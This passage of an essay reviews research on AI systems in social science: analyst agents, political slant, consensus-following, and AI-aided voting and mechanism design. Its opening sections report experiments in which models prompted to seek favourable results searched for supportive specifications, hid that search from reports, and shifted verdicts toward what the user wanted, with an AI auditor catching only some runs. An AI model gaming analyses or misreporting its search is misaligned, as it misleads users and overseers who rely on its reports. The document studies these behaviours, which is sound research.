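If an agent's conclusion can come apart from its estimates, a second AI system might catch the problem by reading the whole analysis. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tried this with a wider range of prompts. They used two Anthropic models and two from the Qwen family, and three questions:

- Do football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin?
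- Did AI assistance make programmers slower in a randomised trial?
- Do Americans who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely?

For each question, they fixed the quantity to estimate and left the other choices to the model.

The researchers also varied the analyst's persona. The neutral persona valued rigour and transparency. A sceptical one suspected the hypothesis was false, and an enthusiastic one was convinced it was true. A confirmation-seeking persona had to carry out a "red-team stress test", searching exhaustively for the most favourable specification it could defend. In the strongest version, the researchers also told the analyst that the report must not mention this search and that the user did not care how the analyst succeeded.

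The strongest persona supported the hypothesis more often than the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the television question and by 66 points, the largest gap, on the randomised programming trial. Randomisation makes the groups comparable, but the analyst still has to decide how to handle recorded times of zero and which characteristics of the programmers and tasks to adjust for. Beliefs alone had much less effect, and the enthusiastic persona's results differed only modestly from the sceptical one's. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) also reports that agents with different personas explored different sets of specifications.

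Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the transcripts of 4,946 runs and failed a third of them. It failed between 21% and 23% of runs for the sceptical, neutral and enthusiastic personas, 53% for the confirmation-seeking persona and 57% for its strongest version. The gap in support was smaller among the runs that passed, but it did not disappear.

An auditor would probably catch less in ordinary use. This one could read the code and intermediate results of every attempt, whereas a journal's referee often sees only the analyses the author chose to report. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models that did the analyses, so it may have shared some of the analysts' blind spots.

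A cue may have less effect when the analysis is specified in detail. Bertran and colleagues gave the models one human team's documented analysis of the red-card data and let them deviate from it where there was reason to. The models' estimates clustered around the team's own.

### Are human analysts any steadier?

People also disagree when they analyse the same data. The red-card question comes from Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), who gave it to 29 teams. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference between players. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the variation in their estimates.

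In the immigration study, eight of 72 human teams (11%) concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, close to the agents' 10% and 15% under the neutral prompt. The agreement is less impressive because the prompt told the agents that an earlier study had found no general effect, and the human teams had reproduced that study. But when Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, had AI models repeat an experiment that 164 human teams had done, the models' results were distributed differently from the teams' results.

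Human researchers can also reach conclusions that don't match their estimates. In the immigration study, the share of a team's results that favoured the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

Researchers disagree about how much prior views influence human results. Bertran and colleagues cite both studies as evidence of a weak link, but Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the immigration data and concluded that ideology was a major reason the teams' estimates differed. Teams opposed to immigration tended to measure the number of immigrants already in a country while using fewer countries and a single survey question. Teams in favour more often measured the flow of new arrivals, included more countries or combined several questions into a scale. Each choice is defensible, so a reader of any one team's paper would have had little reason to suspect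 bias.

The comparison by Alizadeh and colleagues suggests that ideology had little influence on the teams' estimates. The third of teams most opposed to immigration found an average effect of −0.013 standard deviations, against −0.001 for the middle third. In each group, two of the 24 teams concluded "support". If anything, ideology changed these teams' estimates and not their verdicts, the opposite of what the instruction did to Claude Code. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that the two kinds of bias usually go together in people. But the teams had their own opinions, while the agents received an instruction, and people given the same instruction might behave much as Claude Code did.

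Professional incentives already give human researchers a cue about which answer is wanted. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) examined about 100,000 articles in political science journals. Of those that used statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in their abstracts. A research assistant whose supervisor needs a publication might well keep searching for a significant result, as an AI agent would. But the assistant takes longer over each attempt and may eventually object.

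Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found that agents can also influence their users. If the user's hopes have already influenced an agent's answer, the user may mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

### Do the experiments conflict?

A cue changed the estimates for hospital mergers but barely changed them for immigration. Much of this difference may come from what the researchers measured. Allen and Peterson recorded the estimates that a response gave as its answer, while Alizadeh and colleagues used all the estimates in a run. Suppose an agent calculates effects of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points under both prompts, but reports 2 when the prompt is neutral and 0 when the user wants no effect. The reported answer moves by two points, while the average of all five estimates stays at 2. The agents in the immigration study also had to write a plan and follow it, which may have kept their estimates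 steadier.

The kind of cue also matters. In another 20 runs per agent, the immigration prompt gave the agent a belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Claude Code's "support" verdicts rose from two to five and Codex's from three to four, changes that could easily be due to chance. Bertran and colleagues also found that beliefs had only modest effects. But these prompts mostly told the agent what it believed, so they tested how a model plays a biased analyst more than whether it defers to a user. The phrase "I want to show" states the user's own goal, and it moved the best models' estimates.

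Directly telling models to search for favourable results could have large effects when the wording made the search sound legitimate, as "upper-bound point estimate" and "stress test" do. The models may have learned to recognise the words associated with misconduct better than misconduct itself. Such wording does not work on every agent, since Codex remained steady in the immigration study.

It is unclear whether later models do better. Allen and Peterson found that newer models were generally less stable, but the newest they tested dated from around the end of 2025. The agents in the immigration study ran on later models, and one mostly resisted the instruction while the other did not. None of the four experiments included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's results from training for traits such as honesty suggest that developers can reduce the tendency. But a model could stop flattering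 people in conversation and still choose, out of 50 estimates, the one the user most wants. The hospital data and the immigration prompts are available for reuse, so researchers could test each new model on them, as long as they record the reported estimate and the verdict separately.

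## Does AI favour views that are already prevailing?

Consensus-following means favouring the view most common in a field or in the training text more than the evidence warrants, whoever is asking. For example, a model asked whether proportional representation raises turnout may answer yes with more confidence than the evidence allows, because most writing on the subject supports that answer. This can happen even when the user has given no hint of their own opinion.

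Experimenters can detect sycophancy by varying what the user wants and checking whether the answer changes. That method can't detect consensus-following, because a model that follows the consensus gives everyone the same answer. A model could resist every cue in the hospital and immigration experiments and still have this fault.

A user's opinion may affect a chatbot's answers even when the prompt leaves it out, because some chatbots remember earlier conversations. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same election questions with its memory on and off, just before the midterm elections. With memory on, the answers shifted 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party. The shift is small and the analysis is preliminary, but a test of whether a chatbot favours prevailing views needs memory off to exclude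 this effect.

### Where the preference could come from

Training text is one source of bias towards prevailing views. If nine in ten passages on a subject endorse a view, a model that always chose the most likely continuation would endorse it every time. Developers usually let models choose less likely words too, which reduces this effect. Models also have no simple way to discount repetition, such as when a textbook, a hundred sets of lecture notes and a thousand news stories all go back to one study.

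The text may have a political lean as well. City Journal, a think-tank magazine, reports an estimate by Jim Manzi of the Manhattan Institute that roughly 90% of politically relevant social science articles since 1960 leaned left. The estimate may be too high, because Manzi used AI to classify the articles, and *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models frequently label neutral media articles as left-leaning. Even an accurate estimate would not show that the left-leaning articles are wrong.

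Human raters may be another source of bias towards prevailing views. If 70% of raters favour proportional representation, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to answers that favour it, whoever the user is. When raters are evenly divided, the reward model can instead learn to favour answers that agree with the user.

A grader can also reward an argument for having a familiar form. Claude Opus 4, for example, gave high marks to a standard objection that did not apply to the argument about Aunt Dahlia. An unfamiliar argument may score too low because the grader has nothing to compare it with. Rule-based rewards avoid this bias only if the answer key is free of it, and an answer key for economics questions would probably come from textbooks.

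### When following the majority is reasonable

A person who knows little about a subject usually does well to believe what most specialists believe, and so does a model. Agreement with the majority is therefore no evidence of a fault. A test has to show that the model defers more than it should, which requires some idea of how far the evidence ought to move it. Bayes's rule gives one:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

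where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the view is true than if it is false. Suppose the consensus on questions of a certain kind is right nine times in ten, so the odds in its favour are 9 to 1. A new study then finds something three times as probable if the consensus is wrong. The odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. A model that reports 75% still sides with the majority and has reasoned well. A model that stays at 90% has ignored the study, and one that drops to 25% has ignored everything that came before it.

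People disagree about both numbers. Most researchers have instead measured things that are easier to observe, such as whether models do better on familiar topics, whether their ideas resemble each other and whether their answers favour a political party.

### Do AI papers do better on familiar topics?

Researchers can test the first of these using Project APE's 1,000 automatically generated economics papers. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026), a working paper from the Geneva Graduate Institute, examines whether papers on subjects that economists had already written about a lot did better in the project's tournament.

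Zampa used a language model to turn each paper's abstract into a vector, a list of numbers, so that abstracts on similar subjects have similar vectors. The comparison set was about 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000. For each paper i, Zampa found the 100 most similar abstracts and calculated its "literature support",

S(i) = (1/100) × Σ exp((s(i, j) − 1) / τ),

where s(i, j) is the similarity between paper i and neighbour j, with a maximum of 1, and τ controls how quickly a neighbour's weight falls as it becomes less similar. With τ at 0.1, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.37 to the sum, while one with a similarity of 0.7 adds only 0.05. A paper in a crowded area scores high, and a paper with a novel subject scores low.

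Among the AI papers, an increase of one standard deviation in literature support was associated with 45 more rating points (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). Under the usual formula for chess ratings, a 45-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. This difference is modest compared with the human papers' average lead of 480 points over the AI papers. Among the 41 human papers, the same increase in literature support was associated with only 11 more points (−34 to 56).

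The judge is also a language model, so it may rate familiar papers as more convincing because they are familiar. Zampa replies that such a preference should have helped familiar human papers too, but acknowledges that this is only suggestive because there were few human papers. The support is weak because the interval for the human papers includes 45, the estimate for the AI papers. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant on a more cautious version of the rating but not on the main one. The judge was instructed to reward novel questions that challenge conventional wisdom, which is slight evidence against a preference for familiar papers, but models don't always follow such instructions. Zampa suggests having people grade the papers, which would help to settle the matter.

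The measure's comparison set included the APE papers, so an AI paper could be rated well supported partly because it resembled other AI papers.

Literature support also describes a paper's subject, not its conclusion. An abstract arguing that proportional representation lowers turnout would be close to abstracts arguing that it raises turnout. So Zampa's finding, if it holds, means that agents do better where data and research designs are easy to find, but it doesn't show that they defer to accepted answers.

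### Are research ideas becoming more alike?

If agents do their best work on familiar subjects, widespread use could narrow what researchers study. Clauday's *A new paper says AI research agents make science narrower, not broader* summarises Yixuan Tang and Yi Yang's analysis of 37,802 research ideas from six language models. The ideas were more similar to one another than human papers in the same areas were, and they stayed closer to the literature the models had started from. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that research by 900 agents in 35 laboratories was rigorous but less novel than human work, and that the agents still needed human guidance.

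In a much larger study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Models without extended reasoning produced ideas that were similar to one another, while reasoning models produced a wider range. But no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, such as that an electoral system has no effect on turnout. Journals publish few null findings, so a model that learns from journals has few examples to imitate.

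The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. A reward model trained on their ratings predicted expert judgment up to 27% better than leading models did. It would be a useful grader, but it has probably learned the scientists' preference for ideas like their own along with their expertise.

Grant applications show a similar narrowing. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes a study of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health (NIH). Proposals that relied heavily on language models were less distinctive. At the NIH they also won funding more often, which gives applicants a reason to keep writing them. But applicants with conventional ideas may be more likely to use AI, so AI may not have caused all of the difference in distinctiveness.

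Methods seem to converge less than topics. Alizadeh and colleagues found that coding agents varied enough in how they designed their analyses to cast some doubt on the claim that AI homogenises research. City Journal describes agents that took different approaches until researchers showed them top papers on similar questions. The agents then often imitated those papers and converged. An agent starting a real project would normally read the leading papers first, so convergence may be common in practice.

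Andrew Hall, who helped create SnyderBench, funded a project on AI's role in homogenising social science through the grant programme described in *Our Free Systems Fall Grants program* (Hall, 2026). Another grantee, Derek Holliday of George Washington University, asked four models more than 30,000 times whether a data centre would be good or bad for a resident. The models answered "bad" about six times as often as "good", which may be a fair reading of the evidence. But where the resident lived explained at most 3% of the variation in the advice. Water supplies and electricity markets differ a lot between counties, so the models were probably giving people a national argument instead of a local one.

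### Measuring political slant

In 2025 Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer had 10,007 Americans compare anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning.

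Readers mistaking accurate answers for slanted ones is unlikely to explain most of this result, because the topics mainly concerned trade-offs between values, which facts can't settle, and many Democrats saw the slant too. Instructing the AI to be neutral reduced the slant.

The Washington Post ran a test modelled on this research in June 2026. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that the model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every question with left-leaning arguments alone, while Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Even Grok, which Elon Musk's company markets as having conservative views, used left-leaning arguments more often on average.

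Grok behaved very differently when researchers made it choose a candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, describes a test of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The models also searched the web, and Grok often found conservative sources, so differences in sources may explain some of the gap.

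Models from different companies probably learn from much of the same text, so how often views appear in that text can't easily explain such a large gap. The companies' later training and instructions, along with the search results, probably matter more. The models also weren't following local opinion. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. If a left-leaning model is following a majority, it must be the majority of a narrower group, such as academics or the people who rated its answers.

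European results depend on where the local centre lies. The same answer about public health care could be centrist in Sweden but left-leaning in the United States. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that all the chatbots tried on a Danish candidate test came out at the centre or to the left of it. For the Swedish election, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts on 107 issues. Five models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender.

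### Balance and accuracy

Developers mostly measure whether a model treats opposing sides alike, not whether it favours prevailing views. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test using 1,350 pairs of requests, with each pair covering one topic from opposing perspectives. A model scores well if it answers both requests with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

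Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, although GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The models may agree more often because they apply the criteria more carefully or because they share blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports from a manual check that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not engage with the request.

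By October 2026, Anthropic was reporting a 99% even-handedness score for its Claude 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site also ran its own smaller test, in which two of the models passed between 34 and 36 of 36 mirror-prompt pairs.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage and personal opinions. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, and strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's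 responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics, so that figure reveals little about political ones.

A balanced model can still be inaccurate. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that list voting raised turnout in uncontested French elections, and another asks for the opposite. Two equally detailed and persuasive essays would earn full marks for even-handedness, although Bono and Brouard found that turnout fell. An accurate model might lose marks by writing a weaker essay for the first user. Anthropic separately asks Claude to be factually accurate, but the paired test doesn't measure that.

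Training for neutrality can also favour the middle of current opinion. One trait Anthropic has used in training is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". What sounds conservative or liberal depends on what conservatives and liberals believe at the time. In 1852 both main American parties, the Democrats and the Whigs, accepted the Fugitive Slave Act in their platforms. A model trained to sound like neither a Democrat nor a Whig could have treated the abolition of slavery as a fringe position, and a test built from pairs of party positions would not have revealed the problem.

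The choice of topics can have a similar effect. OpenAI drew many of its topics from the main American parties' platforms, and Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by current public opinion. Both choices make sense for a product that millions of voters use, but they give little weight to proposals that neither party has taken up. Anthropic also wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude therefore has to judge whether a consensus exists, and if it sees one where there is none, it could leave out a serious minority view.

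### Testing a model on an old dispute

A sharper test of whether a model follows consensus would use a question on which scholars later changed their minds. Researchers would train the model only on text from before the change, give it the evidence available at the time and ask it to weigh that evidence. The model could not repeat the later view, because it would never have read it.

The minimum wage is a possible case. In the early 1990s most economists expected a higher minimum wage to reduce employment among low-paid workers. New Jersey raised its minimum in 1992 while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not, and the economists David Card and Alan Krueger found that employment at New Jersey's fast-food restaurants did not fall relative to Pennsylvania's. Economists still dispute the size of the effect, but many became less confident that it must be large.

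Researchers could give the restaurant data to a model trained on text up to 1991, then give it the same data with the minimum wage relabelled as a rule about food packaging. If the model accepted the result for packaging but explained it away for wages, the consensus would be influencing its judgment. Some of that influence would be reasonable. To find out how much, researchers could ask the model for its confidence before it saw the data and for the likelihood ratio it assigned to the data, then use Bayes's rule to check its final confidence. This would show whether the model had updated consistently, but not whether its starting confidence was justified.

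The test would also need disputes in which the consensus survived a challenge. Otherwise, a model that always sided with the dissenters would get a perfect score. There is also less old text to train on, and later editions can reveal how a dispute ended. A model trained on so little text might fail because it was bad at statistics, although the packaging version would help detect this.

Simulated data would make current models easier to test. In Allen and Peterson's data, hospital mergers raised prices, as most economists would expect. Researchers could create a second dataset in which mergers lowered prices by the same amount, and give both to a model with a neutral prompt. If the model estimated the rise correctly but consistently underestimated the fall, its estimates would be biased towards the expected result.

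## Can AI design institutions?

Part of institutional design is formal. When a designer specifies a voting rule or an auction and states exactly what it should guarantee, a computer can often check whether the guarantee holds. It can't check in the same way whether the guarantee is worth having, or whether real people will behave as the designer assumed. AI systems trained on checkable tasks should therefore be strongest at the formal part, and their recent results support this.

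### A voting rule that rewards lying

Under the Borda count with three candidates, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the third gets 0. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If everyone votes honestly, B wins. But A's supporters can make A win by falsely ranking B last.

| Ballots | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes honestly | 6 | 7 | 2 |
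| A's supporters report A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B's supporters respond by reporting C, B, A | 6 | 2 | 7 |

The last row shows how this can backfire. If B's supporters anticipate the trick, they can elect C, whom they prefer to A and whom A's supporters like least.

A program can find every opportunity of this kind. Each voter has six possible rankings, so five voters can produce 6^5 = 7,776 profiles, or complete sets of ballots. The program treats each profile as the voters' true preferences, changes some of the ballots, and checks whether the voters whose ballots changed prefer the new winner. If only one voter lies at a time, this takes 7,776 × 5 × 5 = 194,400 comparisons, which a laptop can do easily. A developer could use the number of manipulable profiles as a verifiable reward and train a model to find rules that lower it.

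However, no amount of training would produce a perfect voting rule. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this for a very common type of rule, which picks one winner from ranked ballots without using chance. If at least three candidates can win under such a rule, then either one voter dictates the result or someone can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences.

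The theorem leaves a designer three options, each with a flaw. Majority voting between two candidates gives nobody a reason to lie, but somebody has to choose the two. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice also makes lying pointless, but a candidate with a single supporter could win. The third option is to keep a rule like Borda and tolerate some lying. The proof establishes these options, but people still have to decide which flaw to accept.

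More mathematics can better inform the choice. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures how manipulable voting rules are, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the proof of one of its theorems. In the Borda example, A would need five honest supporters to win outright, so by a simple count the lie is worth two extra votes. A designer can use numbers like this to compare rules, but has to decide how much simplicity to give up for a better score.

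### What AI has proved

Some elections fill a council by letting voters approve as many candidates as they like. Theorists have a precise test of whether the result is proportional. With 100 voters and ten seats, ten voters deserve one seat and 20 deserve two. A group of 20 has a justified complaint if it can name two candidates such that each member approves of more people in that pair than on the elected council. A council that leaves no group with such a complaint is in the "core", and since 2017 theorists had wanted to know whether every election has such a council.

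In May 2026, Becker, Greger and Peters proved in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* that a committee in the core always exists when there are at most seven voters, or at most seven groups whose members cast identical ballots. By September they had proved this for every election, in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (2026). GPT-6 Astra found both the general proof and the new voting rule it relies on.

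The proof gives each voter an imaginary budget of 1 to spend on elected candidates they approve of. The payments have to meet three conditions:

- Each voter keeps in reserve at least as much as they pay for any one candidate.
- No winner receives more than the quota, which is the number of voters who deserve one seat.
- The supporters of any losing candidate together hold less than the quota in reserve.

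If such payments exist, nobody has a justified complaint. Suppose a group wants to replace the council with a set of candidates it likes better. Its members keep paying for any winners in that set and offer their reserves to the newcomers. Each member approves of more candidates in the new set, and each reserve is at least as large as any payment it replaces, so each member spends at least 1. The group's total spending is at least the number of its members. But each winner collects at most the quota, and each newcomer collects less, so the group has too few members to deserve that many seats. The new voting rule picks a council for which such payments exist by spreading the payments as evenly as it can without overcharging anyone for a winner.

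The researchers posed the question, at first wanting only an approximate result, and kept prompting the model to improve it and try other approaches. They also suggested aiming for a property stronger than the core, then verified the proof and rewrote it for human readers. Lean has checked the main theorem. Becker and colleagues observe that the question is now which of the qualifying councils to select. The core doesn't determine this, because it depends only on how many approved candidates each voter gets. It doesn't depend, for instance, on how many women are elected, which was one of the aims of the French reform.

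Computers can also prove that a guarantee is impossible. When people divide goods such as heirlooms, theorists look for a division in which nobody would envy another person's bundle if any single item were removed from it. In *EFX Need Not Exist*, Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) found a case with three people and eight goods where no such division exists. They first found a counterexample with a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions, and then built one that people can verify by hand. With three people, leaving at most one item unassigned always restores the guarantee, but the heirs must decide whether they would rather do that or accept some envy.

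Language models still make mistakes in this work. *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini first proposed a wrong algorithm, then the right approach with a wrong proof that it couldn't repair. In a later session, it proved the missing step on its first attempt. The errors did little damage because specialists can check a proof.

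People and models can also improve each other's results. In *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026), AI tools drafted a method for dividing goods that gives nobody a reason to lie and guarantees each person at least 1/7 of a fair share. The researchers found a better framework for the argument and raised the guarantee to 2/13. GPT-6 Pro then used their ideas to raise it to 1/6.

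Researchers could test RegretNet, a neural network that designs auctions, against known answers. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reports that it found the best auctions where theorists had already proved which were best, and that in other cases its auctions earned sellers more than earlier designs had. Testing a system this way is a sensible way to build trust in it before using it where nobody knows the answer. But it works only when everyone agrees on the aim, such as the seller's revenue.

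### A redistribution rule that won votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to win votes so that they wouldn't have to choose a principle of fairness themselves. The AI was a neural network trained with reinforcement learning, not a language model, and it designed a rule for a four-player game.

In each of ten rounds, players received coins and chose how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players. One player always received 10 coins, while the others received between 2 and 10 each, depending on the group. Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the three poorer players each contribute both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins. Three standard rules would divide it as follows.

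| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Dividing the payout according to the coins each player contributed preserves the initial inequality. Dividing it according to the fraction of their coins each player contributed reduces the inequality, but the rich player gets back only half of what they put in and has little reason to contribute again.

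The researchers trained virtual players to imitate how people had played and voted, then let the AI search for a rule these players would vote for. New groups of people played under the AI's rule and a rival, and voted for the one they preferred. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against division by coins and 54.5% against division by fraction. It also won 63.3% against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote. Where the initial inequality was greatest, it got only 47.4% against division by fraction, though this narrow loss could be due to chance.

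The winning rule also paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. Players apparently liked a rule that made allowances for poorer players and punished free riding.

A second AI learned from simulated players who maximised their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, it paid mostly the three poorer players, seemingly a good way to win a majority, but the rich player soon stopped contributing and the poorer players lost out too. Overall, 57.2% of participants preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. A wrong assumption about how people behave can therefore undermine a design even if the optimisation is faultless.

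Winning the vote shows that a rule is popular but not that it is just. The poorer players outnumbered the rich one three to one, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a tyranny of the majority. They also reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to remain responsible for carrying out policy.

A follow-up, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), trained the AI to maximise players' total earnings instead of votes. Four players drew money from a common pool and chose how much to give back. Under equal allocation, only 5% of games reached round 40 with all four still active. When allocations depended on what people had returned, 60% of games lasted, but never with all four active, because anyone who gave nothing back got nothing from then on. The AI's rule cut off free riders only briefly and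 was more generous when the pool was full. It kept 65% of games going, more than half of them with everyone still active, and players earned about 150% more than under the best simple rule.

The researchers then studied the AI's behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. This rule performed about as well, and players liked it better. That is encouraging for institutional design because citizens can object to a rule they understand much more easily than to a neural network.

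### Helping people agree

Another system, the Habermas Machine, drafts statements that a group might agree on. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

Participants in groups of about five privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these predictions as ballots in a simulated election. Participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and criticised the winner, and the system revised it.

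Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and earned a bonus for winning, but they weren't professionals. Participants' views also moved closer together. The gap between the majority's and minority's shares of a group, which is 20 points in a 60–40 split, grew by about eight points on average. It didn't grow when participants only read each other's opinions. The AI's statements also reflected minority views. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the critiques.

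The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert testimony and the system doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement. The system's training rewards text that a whole group will endorse, much as ordinary training can reward agreement with a single user.

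Later work has questioned whether endorsement is the right aim. A critique in Communications of the ACM objects that the study didn't measure whether participants came to respect or understand each other. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from several critiques that people must also be able to trace and contest how the system represents them. People may also not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans in which respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, although they didn't see any of the AI's output.

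Participants also have limited time to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) tries to address this by letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would allow many more people to take part, but it gives up some of what the original experiment achieved, because people have less reason to reconsider their views when they don't deliberate themselves.

### From a model to a country

A design that works in a model or a game can still fail in a country because its objective omits something people value. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kidney transplants in the United States. In the early 2000s, the allocation system took into account how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain. Critics objected that it neglected medical urgency and might treat the elderly and some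 other groups unfairly. A new ten-variable formula took 20 years of consultation.

A more powerful optimiser can make such an omission worse because it pursues the stated objective further. The AI Economist, a system for designing taxes in a simulated economy, maximised productivity multiplied by equality. Tacchetti and colleagues report that it set marginal tax rates above 50% at every income level and as high as 80% for people on lower incomes. Few voters would accept these rates, but the system's objective did not include voter approval.

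People also adapt to new rules. Even the AI Economist's simulated citizens learned to shift income between tax years to pay less. Virtual players trained to imitate people may not reproduce such responses, because they learned from behavior under existing rules. Participants may also act strategically during the design process if they know their behavior will shape the final rule. In Koster's first game, for example, a group of rich players could contribute little during data collection to teach the AI that taxing them isn't worthwhile.

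In the experiments, software paid out exactly what the rule required, but a government relies on officials, such as inspectors, police and election staff, who have interests of their own. Suppose a law fines a factory £100,000 for polluting a river. An inspector who discovers the pollution could offer to overlook it for £20,000, leaving both better off. Doubling the fine would only let the inspector ask for more. A model that includes the factory but not the inspector will therefore overestimate how well the law works. Officials also decide which designs a country adopts, and a party that owes its majority to plurality voting has little reason to give it up in response to a theorem about fair councils.

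Human designers face all these problems too. People designed the old kidney system, and legislators wrote tax codes with loopholes long before AI. AI should therefore be judged by whether its designs are better or worse than those people would produce in the same position. In Koster's redistribution game, at least, it did better than the human referees. AI can also help look for weaknesses, for instance by training simulated players to exploit a rule before anyone adopts it. That would be a useful precaution, but METR found that agents were weak at anticipating adversaries, which suggests they would miss some tricks that people think of.

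Governments can also test a design in stages, starting with a few volunteers or towns and expanding only if the results are good. This is probably the best protection against a bad design, whoever produced it. But a small trial can't reveal everything, because national parties may not bother to adapt to a voting rule that applies in ten villages, and an inspector may behave better while researchers are watching.

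Introducing a reform in stages also helps only if evaluators measure the right outcomes and legislators wait for the results. France introduced its list system in stages, but extended it to every municipality a year before Bono and Brouard published their evidence from uncontested races. Measuring only turnout would have missed the rise in blank and spoiled ballots.

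## Can AI do political theory?

AI could settle the question about fair councils because theorists had already defined what counts as a justified complaint. Political theorists do much of their work before such a definition exists, while people still disagree about what fairness, freedom or democracy requires.

Some political theorists analyse concepts. Philip Pettit, for example, argues that people are unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Critics test such an analysis by looking for a case where it gives the wrong answer. Other theorists argue for principles, such as John Rawls's principle that inequalities must benefit the worst off to be just. Critics ask whether the premises are plausible and whether the principle follows from them.

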